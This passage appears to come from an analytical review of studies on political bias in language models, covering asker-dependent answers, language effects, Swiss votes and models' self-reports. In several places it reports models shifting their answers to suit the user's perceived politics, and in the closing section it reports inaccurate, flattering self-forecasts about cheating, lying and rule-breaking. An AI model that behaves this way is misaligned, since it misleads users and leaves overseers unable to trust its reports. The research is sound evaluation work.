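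A separate probe gives the most direct evidence about the imagined asker. For the same 30 questions, the researchers asked each model which option "the person asking this question wants to hear", and then asked for its own answer. They counted the option that Democrats favoured most relative to Republicans as Democrat-coded. When the asker was unidentified, the models picked this option as the one the asker wanted to hear 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. These predictions may not explain the models' own lean towards Democratic answers. They could instead result from that lean, because a model that treats an answer as correct may also predict that the asker wants to hear it.

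Other results in the supplement fit poorly with the idea of an imagined left-wing auditor. When the researchers asked for a description of the asker, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, but the asker's average perceived ideology was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), near the midpoint. Introductions from a student, an "ordinary American" and a retiree filling in a mailed survey changed the average distance from Democrats by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the left lean came mostly from adjusting answers to suit an imagined academic, the retiree should have received noticeably different answers.

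The baseline lean to the left is real, as Törnberg and Schimmel accept, and it appeared in all six models on all three instruments. A habit of agreeing would not explain it on the Political Compass. By their count, agreeing is the right-wing answer to 36 of the propositions and the left-wing answer to only 20, so a model that simply tended to agree would score as right-wing. But one sentence about the asker can reverse the lean, so it is not a consistent position.

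### Who the user is and what the user thinks

A user who writes "As a conservative Republican" reveals their general politics but not their opinion on the question at hand. Fu, Meng and colleagues separated the two in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (August 2026). They wrote 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short factual event that gives both sides some support. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, low-wage workers' hourly pay rises by 20%, and 12% of small businesses report moving to neighbouring areas.

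Thirteen models then commented on each event in up to 200 words. Each prompt contained the event alone or added a description of the user, a first-person opinion about the event, or both. The descriptions covered nine political groups from Pew's 2021 typology. Three graders scored every comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). In a check, the graders agreed only moderately with human raters.

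Fu and colleagues measured a signal's pull as the gap between the shift it caused in its right-leaning version and the shift it caused in its left-leaning one. The size of the pull varied enormously:

| Model | Pull of identity | Pull of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative number means Kimi tended to argue against the opinion it had just read. Across the 13 models, those that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion (rank correlation −0.76). A sycophancy test based only on stated opinions would make Kimi look independent.

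When a user supplied both signals, their effects were not additive. The average combined shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the separate shifts summed to between 6.6 and 10.5. When the signals conflicted, the user's identity sometimes had more effect than the argument. For example, when a user from the group Pew calls Committed Conservatives argued for the left-wing side, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost seven points to the right.

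The comments also showed fewer signs of bias when the model knew the user's identity than when it knew the user's opinion. Graders marked several kinds of bias, using categories inspired by OpenAI's political-bias test. They found that 9% of the baseline comments omitted one side's facts or arguments, compared with 20% when the model knew the user's identity and 28% when it knew the user's opinion. Readers may therefore find it harder to notice a slant based on identity.

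The prompts described users' political views as well as their "identity". The description of Faith and Flag Conservatives, for instance, includes their age and religion, but also their strong support for Donald Trump, restrictive views on abortion and preference for military strength over diplomacy. The instructions also said that the model was writing for a user with this background, which gave it some reason to tailor its answers.

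In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) combined ideology, race, gender, age and education into 2,700 invented user profiles and gave models survey questions from the United States, Britain and Australia under each profile. Stated ideology had the strongest influence in every model they analysed, while the other four traits had small and inconsistent effects. The political details in Fu and colleagues' descriptions therefore probably affected the models' answers more than age or churchgoing did.

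In the same experiment, recent models still answered liberal and conservative users differently. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to the two groups was 0.61 points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. For the open-weight models it ranged from 0.83 to 1.48. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts with a profile, and it failed more often when the user was conservative. The researchers left it out of this comparison, but answering conservatives less often is also a way of treating users differently.

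### Signals in ordinary conversations

Few people state their party before asking a question, but their vocabulary can suggest which one they support. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models. The two phrases differ slightly in meaning, so some reversals may be responses to the content of the question rather than to the person asking.

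Chatbots can also carry information from one conversation to the next. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) gave ChatGPT (GPT-4o) a user's views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, through either its custom instructions or its memory, then asked in a new chat for three ways to improve America. When the custom instructions contained Republican-leaning views, the suggestions included finishing physical barriers at the border, though none of the stored views concerned immigration. When they contained Democratic-leaning views, the suggestions included clean energy and automatic voter registration. The study used one reply per condition for this question, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

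Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of stored information on a much larger scale, mostly outside politics. They placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message that called for some disagreement. Unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message, not just to the extra text.

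Invented profiles state a user's views more plainly than most real conversations do. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) therefore used two weeks of ordinary chatbot conversations from 38 students at American colleges, who sent an average of 90 queries each. Two models wrote political explanations with and without access to these conversations, and the participants rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the political views of 71% of participants at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. With access to the conversations, explanations moved closer to a participant's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly, and the shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

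## Whether positions hold across questions, languages and concrete decisions

A person who wants more generous child benefits will usually say so to both a pollster and a friend, and vote accordingly. If a chatbot has political views in a similar sense, they should also carry over from one kind of question to another. In *Beyond prompt brittleness*, Tanise Ceron's group proposed two criteria for this, reliability and consistency. A model is reliable if it takes the same side on a statement however the researchers word it, which the group calls a political bias. To have a political worldview, a model must also be consistent, taking matching sides on related statements, either within one policy area or along the whole left-right divide.

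The group tested six early models, the largest of them Llama 2 70B, on the voting-advice statements that Ceron later reused to study training data. For comparison, six students answered 50 of the statements in several versions. Llama 2 70B answered paraphrased statements about as consistently as the students did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 against their 0.90 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). The models did much worse on negated statements. An answer should flip when the statement is negated, so a good score is well below zero. The students averaged −0.69, and no model scored below −0.36.

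The researchers then kept only the statements on which a model had passed every reliability test. On these, the larger models favoured environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but also law and order, and took no clear side on migration. The researchers concluded that the models had political biases but no consistent worldview. Their standard for consistency seems partly too strict, because plenty of voters want both generous pensions and tough policing. The lack of a clear side on migration is better evidence that a model has no settled position on that issue.

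Left-wing and centre parties agree with more of the study's statements than right-wing parties do, so a model that simply tends to agree would look left-wing. When the researchers scored an imaginary model that agreed with every statement, it matched left-wing and centre parties far more often than right-wing ones. The real models still sided more with the left when the researchers analysed agreements and disagreements separately.

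### The same models on a questionnaire and a ballot

Barmettler gave models two tests drawn from Swiss politics. The first was Smartvote, a voting advice application with questions such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Sixty-six models answered in German between January 2025 and March 2026, choosing "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no". The second test used 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine leading models received text from the official voter booklet and had to vote yes or no. They saw each proposal in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and at three lengths: a summary, a summary with background, and the full booklet with the arguments of both sides. This produced about 5,100 answers. The main comparison uses the German summaries and only eight models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused.

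For each model, Barmettler ranked the six main parties from left to right and again by how often the model agreed with them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of parties and d is the difference between a party's two ranks. A model scores −1 if it agrees most with the party furthest left and less with each party further right. The average score was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums.

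The positive correlation mostly reflects a peak in agreement with the centre, not a lean to the right. A hypothetical model could agree most with the Centre party, followed by the Liberals, the Green Liberals, the Greens, the People's Party and finally the Social Democrats. Its squared rank differences would add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/210 = 0.37, even though the People's Party, which is furthest right, comes second to last. In the actual results, five of the eight models moved from agreeing most with the left to agreeing most with the Centre party. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most with the Green Liberals both times. Average agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points and with the Liberals by only 6.

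The study's p-value of 0.008 is the lowest the test can give with eight pairs, which means all eight correlations moved in the same direction. The shift is therefore hard to attribute to chance, even with only eight models, but its cause is much less certain.

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models endorse progressive principles in the abstract but become cautious when they face a specific bill. But Smartvote is a poor example of an abstract test, because its question about a minimum wage of 4,000 francs is about as specific as a referendum question. The models also saw arguments for and against each Smartvote question but only a summary of each referendum, and the topics and answer options were different. Barmettler concedes that the effect of the answer options is hard to separate from a real change in behaviour.

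The study does argue that moving from four options to two cannot reverse the direction of a gradient, but arithmetically it can. Smartvote agreement depends on the squared distance between answers scored 100, 75, 25 and 0. Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to three questions:

| | Answers | Agreement on four-point scale | Agreement on yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | rather no, rather no, rather yes | 83% | 1 of 3 |
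| Party B | no, yes, yes | 77% | 2 of 3 |

The model is closer to Party A on the first scale and to Party B on the second, although its positions are the same on both. The change of scale alone seems unlikely to have moved all eight models in the same direction. Because the study's data are public, researchers could recode the Smartvote answers as yes or no and recalculate the gradients to see how much of the shift remains.

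As noted earlier, a model's position on Smartvote did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums (ρ = −0.25), but this is weaker evidence than the shift itself. With eight models, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 0.55, so a fairly strong positive relationship is still possible. The models' Smartvote positions also varied little, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

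### Voting no, and remembering the result

Two models hardly ever voted yes. Grok 4.20 voted no on 94% of the proposals and Mistral Large on 83%. If this reflected ideology, they should have rejected one side's proposals more often than the other's. Barmettler identified 23 proposals on which a yes was the progressive vote and 17 on which it was the conservative one. A calculation like the one for the order of answer options separates the lean from the habit:

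progressive lean = (no rate on conservative proposals − no rate on progressive proposals)/2

habit of voting no = (sum of the two no rates)/2 − 0.5

| Model | No on progressive proposals | No on conservative proposals | Progressive lean | Habit of voting no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 94% | 0.015 | 0.425 |
| Mistral Large | 78% | 88% | 0.05 | 0.33 |

In both models, the habit of voting no is far larger than the political lean, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The habit can still make a model appear to have a political position. Left-wing parties recommend a yes more often because they more often want change, so a model that rejects everything will disagree with them most. It will look centrist or conservative, just as an imaginary model that agreed with every voting-advice statement looked left-wing. However, the other six models also shifted, even though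 they voted yes about as often as no.

GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of the Swiss electorate in 47 of 48 cases (97.9%), which few human commentators could do without looking up the results. Another possible explanation is that the model recalled the outcomes. The referendums and their results were in the news, and probably in the training data, and each prompt gave the title and date of the vote, which would help a model recall the result.

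Barmettler checked for the effect of memory by comparing votes held before and after a model's release. Command A's match with the public fell from 80% to 75%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 75% to 62.5%. Neither drop was significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so a single vote changes the figure by 12.5 points. Barmettler gives no such figures for GPT-5.4, the model for which memory is the most plausible explanation.

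Memorised results could partly explain why models sided with the centre, because the centre parties are often on the winning side of Swiss referendums and a model that repeated the results would appear to agree with them. Barmettler disagrees, arguing that knowing the result does not determine which party a model agrees with. Barmettler also argues that a model that remembered the results should give the same answer in every language. Mistral and Llama did not, which is a good reason to doubt that they were relying on memory. But GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, which is what we would expect if it were relying on memory.

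### The same question in another language

Among the other models, consistency across the four Swiss languages ranged from 93.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 down to 58.3% for Llama 4 Maverick and 50% for Mistral Large. Llama voted yes on 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian. Mistral's share of yes votes rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, though it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Changing the amount of information had less effect, and models gave the same vote at all three lengths in 81 to 96% of cases.

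French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently, for example on welfare and European integration. Barmettler found no sign that the models' French and German answers differed on the same proposals as the voters did. The models therefore did not appear to pick up the politics of each language's speakers, although the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

A change of language can also reverse comparisons between models, which held up well when researchers varied only the English wording. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French. Depending on the language and the axis, four or five of the ten pairs of models reversed their English order. If the orders in two languages were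 unrelated, five reversals would be expected. Some pairs were very close in English, so a small shift was enough to reverse them. With independent translations, the broad pattern persisted, but individual shifts changed in size and sometimes in direction.

Other researchers have found much smaller effects of language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Franziska Weeber's group, which used voting-advice statements in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences between languages. Before testing this, Weeber's group kept only the six of 15 models that met its criteria for robustness, which probably removed many of the models that a change of language would affect most. *Navigating the digital spectrum* gave small models political roles to play in 14 languages. Changing the language often moved Compass scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points but rarely changed which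 role a set of answers resembled.

*Clash of Languages* makes the largest claim about the effect of language. It studied 11 models in use in early 2026, across 16 languages and 14 topics. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages arguing for one side, ten arguing against it and ten in response to neutral requests. The researchers converted each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sides apart. They then used the classifier to place the neutral passages on a line between the sides. The average position of those passages is the model's "neutral point" for that topic and language.

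Language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variance as the choice of model did, but the systematic part was only 12% of the total. The other 88% was variation among passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language, mainly because the prompts were worded differently. Language therefore explains about 7.5% of all the variation and the choice of model about 1.4%, so the wording of the prompt affects a single passage far more than either.

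No language was further to one side overall. Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic, so a language might move the neutral point one way on gender and the other way on crime. The models shared a pattern, with the average of ten models predicting the eleventh's results at a correlation of 0.61. However, all the models were tested with the same translated phrases, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a language from the effect of those translations. Their own check suggests that translation could matter a good deal, since swapping one neutral word for a near-synonym, such as "about" for "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.163 units on average, more than half the 0.284 units from changing the language.

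A model's neutral point also depends on how it argues each side. If it argues against immigration more mildly in Thai than in English, its neutral point can move even if its neutral passages are equivalent in the two languages. The measure therefore shows that the relationship between the model's three kinds of text changes with the language, but not that Thai users get more left-wing or right-wing answers.

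### When the language belongs to one side

Language effects have a clearer political direction in disputes between countries. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) collected 30 issues concerning the United States and 30 concerning China from news coverage. They framed each issue in three ways and inserted each version into 100 realistic writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or the outline of a report. Two American and two Chinese models answered all 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each response by how favourable it was to the issue.

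The table subtracts the share of negative texts from the share of positive ones, in percentage points, based on the published distributions:

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen-3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

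All four models wrote much more favourably about the China issues in Chinese than in English, and three of them went from mostly negative to mostly positive. Lim and Röttger conclude that English prompts favour the United States and Chinese prompts favour China. The claim about Chinese prompts is well supported. On the US issues, however, only the Chinese models became more negative in Chinese, while both American models became slightly more positive. A favourable text about a "US issue" is also not always favourable to the United States, because one of these issues is the strengthening of ties between China and Russia in opposition to it.

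Averaged over all issues, changing the language altered the distribution of stances only slightly more than changing the model's country of origin (0.0663 against 0.0559 on a measure of how much distributions differ). These effects are much closer in size than those in *Clash of Languages*, where the ratio was five to one. The ratio depends on which models, languages and topics the researchers choose, and Lim and Röttger chose models from two rival countries and asked about the rivalry.

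In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with nine models and 24 issues. When a dispute involved countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. A likely reason is that most text in a language presents its speakers' view of the conflict. The language may also serve as a clue to who is asking, like a statement of party membership. Either way, two people on opposite sides of a dispute could ask the same chatbot about it and each receive an answer that supports their own side.

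### Parliamentary motions and politicians' posts

Barmettler predicts that models will move to the right on any test with concrete trade-offs, in any country. Models' votes on parliamentary motions seem to contradict this. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions and compared the results with the parties' votes. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with parties on the right and far right.

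Motions and referendums differ in ways that could explain this. The researchers removed the preambles and kept only each motion's proposal, so the prompts often left out its costs and any case against it. Most of the models were also small and old, such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. If left-wing parties vote for more motions than right-wing parties do, a model that tends to answer "for" will resemble the left-wing parties. An imaginary model that supported every motion would have been a useful baseline here too.

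The study's second measure gives less clear results. Political scientists regularly rate European parties on economic and cultural scales from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the relationship between votes and these ratings to place the models on the same scales. In the Netherlands, the models landed at about 4 to 6 on the economic scale and 5 to 6 on the cultural one, where the main green and left-wing parties score 1 to 2. That puts the models near the middle of both scales, even though their votes matched left-wing parties most often. This method tends to place a model that votes incoherently near the middle, much as small models can look moderate on the Political Compass.

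In a more informative experiment, researchers attributed the same motions to each party in turn and calculated an index of how much a model's support changed compared with no attribution. If a model backs 60 of 100 unattributed motions but only 45 when they are attributed to the Spanish far-right party Vox, the index is −15%. Support usually fell most for parties on the right and far right, and GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern strongly in all three countries. The text of the motions stayed the same, so their costs and topics can't explain the change.

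*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to predict how members of the European Parliament had voted, and the predictions were more accurate for left-wing and centre groups. This result measures how well models predict votes, not which views they hold. A model can predict the Greens well because it has read more about them or because they vote as a bloc.

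*Whose Side Are You On?* introduces a benchmark of 4,600 social media posts by governing and opposition politicians in 23 countries. For each post, a model answered five multiple-choice questions, wrote a reply and wrote a comment to accompany a repost. Gemma 3 12B gave sufficiently similar multiple-choice answers in 1,460 of 2,000 cases. All three methods agreed in 714 of those, which is 48.9% of them but only 36% of the full 2,000. As noted earlier, some of the disagreements came from hesitant replies rather than contradictions.

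On some subjects the models were much more consistent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 4 of 100 posts from Russia's governing bloc and opposed 17, while it supported 42 posts from the Russian opposition and opposed 2. Summaries of its answers show that it supported Ukrainian sovereignty and opposed Russian aggression and political repression. A model can evidently have a fairly stable position on a particular war without having a stable ideology. Even so, GPT-5.6 Luna took no consistent side on the other 79 posts from the governing bloc.

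### The case for a general lean

If every test has its own flaws, agreement between very different tests should count for something. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, applies this reasoning to 20 chatbot models, the latest of them from 2024. It combines four methods:

- comparing the models' vocabulary with 2,000 two-word phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, such as "gun violence" and "southern border";
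- having GPT-4o-mini label the models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning;
- having GPT-4o-mini rate how positively the models wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists;
- giving the models three political questionnaires ten times each.

On average, the models leaned left by all four methods. They used more Democratic vocabulary, made mostly left-leaning recommendations, wrote more warmly about left-of-centre figures and scored left of centre on the questionnaires. A habit of agreeing with short statements might explain the questionnaire scores, but it would hardly affect which phrases a model uses in an essay. The agreement between methods is therefore better evidence of a left lean than many more questionnaires would be.

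But the methods share some weaknesses. All four were in English and focused mostly on American politics. Two used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, so a political lean in its labels would affect both. It is also doubtful that a score of zero on the vocabulary measure means a text is neutral. Rozado validated the measure on 48 news outlets, where it correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of their politics, but this only shows that it puts the outlets in roughly the right order. Rozado also suggests that Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English, in which case even a balanced text would look somewhat Democratic.

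Rozado's overall ranking can identify the models that lean least, but it can't show which way a model leans or whether it is neutral. To combine the methods, Rozado converted each set of results to z-scores, which subtract the average model's score and divide by the standard deviation, so zero marks the average model rather than the political centre. For example, three models with raw scores of −6, −4 and −2 receive z-scores of −1, 0 and 1, though all three are left of centre on the original scale. Gemma 1.1 2B, the smallest model in the list, ranked first, while the 7B version came 16th. The smaller model may have been more balanced, or its answers may just have been less coherent.

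Rozado's results are compatible with Barmettler's on the Swiss referendums. None of Rozado's four methods involved asking a model to accept or reject a specific proposal, and Barmettler did not examine how models write about politicians. A model could use Democratic vocabulary, write warmly about left-wing leaders and still vote no on most bills.

### How to tell a disposition from an artefact

If a model has a political disposition, its past answers should help predict its answers to new questions. For example, if a questionnaire suggests that a model favours strong climate policy, the model should vote for a carbon tax it has never seen and against a proposal to abolish one. Grok's habit of voting no would produce the predicted vote on abolition but not on the new tax. The prediction should also hold when someone else translates the proposals, and when the model writes a speech instead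 of choosing an option.

A model with a real political disposition can still answer differently when the question changes, though. A voter who likes railways can, without inconsistency, reject a particular line after learning that it will cost 20 billion francs, and so can a model. The move towards the centre in the Swiss study might be a reasonable response to concrete bills or a product of the two-option format. It is impossible to tell which, because the topics, answer options and information all changed at once.

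A better experiment would change one feature at a time. Researchers could invent a railway proposal, keep the answer options fixed and raise the cost in steps. If support falls gradually, the model is probably taking the cost into account. They could then keep the cost fixed and remove the "rather yes" and "rather no" options. If support collapses after that change, the format is responsible. Running both versions in several languages, along with a proposal to cancel the same line, would reveal most of the patterns described above. Because the proposal is invented, the model could not repeat a result from its training data.

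The experiment with party names already has this design, since it changes only the name. A dislike of right-wing parties is therefore the best-supported candidate for a real disposition in these older models, and it also fits Rozado's results on public figures. This dislike may have little to do with policy. A model could rate a motion lower because Vox proposed it and support the same motion when the Social Democrats propose it.

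## What a model's account of its own neutrality is worth

A chatbot asked whether it dislikes right-wing parties will usually deny it. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu note that ChatGPT answers direct questions about its politics by saying that it is a language model and holds no such views. For *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (2025), Neuman, Coleman and colleagues gave seven chatbots twelve established ideology scales and a new index of current American issues in mid-2025, then asked them to explain their answers. Gemini referred to "my own (non-existent) political stance", and Meta AI replied that it did not identify as liberal or conservative.

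Whether Gemini's denial was accurate depends on the test. On the twelve scales, its average score was about the same as its own estimate for a typical American. But on the index, the seven chatbots preferred a more liberal policy to the current one in all but a few scattered cases.

### A denial that training rewards

A model can learn to deny having political opinions even if no one has measured its opinions. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that come closer to its list of character traits, including not being identifiable as conservative or liberal. That trait concerns the impression a reply makes, so a model could satisfy it by having no political lean or by having one that readers can't detect. Another trait is to provide information on subjects such as abortion and gun control because it isn't the model's place to offer an opinion. That is a reason for a model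 to withhold its opinions, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the model has none.

In a 2024 post on Claude's character, Anthropic warned that training a model to say it has no political opinions makes it appear more objective than it is, because models pick up biases throughout training, some of them by accident. Anthropic preferred models that are honest about whatever leanings they end up with. This is hard to combine with the trait of not being identifiable as left or right, since a model that openly reported a slight lean to the left would violate it.

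OpenAI similarly wants its models to default to objectivity and avoid steering users with an agenda. Askell and Carlsmith concede that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution they wrote for it. A chatbot that describes itself as balanced may therefore be repeating its developer's intentions, whether or not training achieved them.

A study of one small model shows how training can produce neutral text without removing the ability to write partisan text. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the base model and the post-trained Instruct model. Earlier work had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the Instruct model's internal activity that separates Republican text from Democratic text. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences and measured where each sentence fell along that direction. The base model's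 scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, while the Instruct model's ranged only from −0.01 to 0.39. The two versions also completed the sentences differently. For example, the base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the Instruct model described the proposal neutrally.

The partisan direction was still present after training, and the earlier work had shown that pushing the Instruct model along it could intensify partisan content. Tam therefore calls the model's neutrality functional rather than structural. But this direction is not a hidden opinion, since any model that can write both Democratic and Republican speeches has to represent the difference between them. Tam also notes that the base model's scores can't be read as left or right, because the direction came from the Instruct model. The study does show that a model's denial of political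 opinions could accurately describe its usual output and still reveal little about what it would write under other conditions.

### Why an admission is no better evidence

If a user repeats "be honest, you lean left" several times, a chatbot that first claimed to be neutral may agree. But the repetition also indicates what the user wants to hear, and *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that models' answers shift with who seems to be asking.

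A model's admission of political bias is useful evidence only if biased models make it much more often than unbiased ones. Suppose half of all models are biased, and that under pressure 90% of the biased models and 80% of the unbiased ones say they are biased. Out of 100 models, 45 would say so correctly and 40 incorrectly. An admission would raise the probability that a model is biased from 50% to 45/85, or about 53%.

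A detailed explanation doesn't make a model's account of itself much more trustworthy, because the model can assemble one from what people have written about chatbots. ChatGPT told Neuman and colleagues that its answers reflected training on human feedback, particularly from labellers who emphasise compassion, equality and inclusion. *Navigating the digital spectrum* describes a very similar explanation as the dominant one in the research literature. ChatGPT's explanation could be correct, but a model that was only repeating the literature would give it too.

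Models can also produce an explanation for whatever score they give. One of the twelve scales measures how far a respondent defends the existing social system. Gemini scored higher than it estimated a typical American would, and attributed this to training data full of themes such as "American exceptionalism". DeepSeek scored lower than its own estimate for a typical American, and attributed this to training data that included critiques of the system. Both explanations sound plausible, but neither model could check its explanation because models keep no record of what each stage of training did to them, as Neuman and colleagues acknowledge.

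Fluent self-criticism does not imply good judgement either. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which writer was 17, which 28 and which 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and several models usually attributed it to an adult. In most sessions, Lee then revealed the correct ages and asked the model to explain its choices. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions in which the model had no information about where the answers came from.

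| Model | Accuracy (chance is 33%) | Average confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model, the least accurate and the most confident. Lee calls this "confession without correction". The contrast with Claude Fable 5 follows partly from the test's setup, since a model that matches the answers correctly has no mistake to explain. GPT-4o, which was about as inaccurate as DeepSeek, is a better comparison, and its explanations mentioned stereotyping far less often. How much a model criticized itself seems to have depended more on its style than on how wrong it was. DeepSeek also opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user.

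Lee's study used only three texts, none of them political, and counted a word stem instead of judging what each explanation meant. Each session was separate, so DeepSeek couldn't learn from its mistakes. Even so, a chatbot that gives a thoughtful account of its political bias may be no fairer than one that gives a clumsy account or no account at all.

### Asking models to forecast their own behaviour

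Researchers can test a self-report if it predicts something measurable. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would behave in certain ways and compared the answers with the models' actual behaviour. The nine behavioural evaluations covered demographic bias, giving in to a user's objections, exam performance, cheating on tasks, misuse of tools, lying under pressure, breaking rules (two evaluations) and harmful actions by AI agents. The 12 entries were six small or mid-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), with each leading model entered twice, once with reasoning and once without.

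Each evaluation has several conditions. The test of whether a model gives in to objections uses exam subjects as its conditions, and measures how often the model abandons a correct answer in each subject when the user disagrees. If a model gives in more often on law than on physics, an accurate self-report should predict a higher rate for law. Blandfort and Pawar therefore scored forecasts mainly by their correlation with the measured rates.

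They also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". A model could forecast its own behaviour reasonably well just from knowing how chatbots tend to behave, so only an advantage for the question about itself would suggest self-knowledge. The average correlations showed no such advantage:

| Information given to the model | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general |
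|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The general question did about as well as the personal one, since the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The models' forecasts from the exact items also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 against 0.27). Given its own measured record from other conditions, a model's forecasts scored 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, scored 0.28. The average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour better than any of these forecasts, at 0.53, and can be computed without asking the model any questions.

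A lack of self-knowledge is only informative where models differ from one another. Models mostly find the same exam subjects hard, so there is little for a model to know about itself in particular. They differed much more in demographic bias and in breaking rules, so the self-reports had more opportunity to be more accurate than the general forecasts. The best evidence for self-knowledge is a partial correlation of 0.12 that remained after Blandfort and Pawar accounted for how the other models behaved. It appeared when a model saw the exact items, and careful reading of those items could also explain it.

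The models often denied the behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to objections 0% of the time in every exam subject. In an invented political example of how such a denial scores, researchers measure how often two models give one side's request the weaker answer, and find the same rates for both. Before the test, Model A predicts 0% for every topic, while Model B predicts rates that are 20 points too high for every topic.

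| Topic | Measured rate | Model A's self-report | Model B's self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| Policing | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Abortion | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Trade | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Guns | 30% | 0% | 50% |

The study calculates the bias of a self-report as the average difference between prediction and measurement:

bias = (1/n) × Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)

Here n is the number of conditions, ŷᵢ is the predicted rate and yᵢ is the measured rate. Model A's bias is (−5 − 20 − 40 − 10 − 30)/5 = −21 percentage points, and Model B's is +20. The two biases are almost equal in size, but Model B's predictions have a correlation of 1 with the measured rates, so a user could learn from them that abortion is the topic to check first. Model A's correlation is undefined because the formula divides by a measure of how much the predictions vary, which is zero here. Blandfort and Pawar count undefined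 correlations as zero, so blanket denials help explain why the average correlation for direct self-reports is only 0.04.

First-person answers were also flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' direct self-reports were 15 percentage points lower than their answers about AI agents in general. With the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On exam performance, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the forecasts. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main findings. The leading models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of the smaller models, though the margin of error allows for a modest gain.

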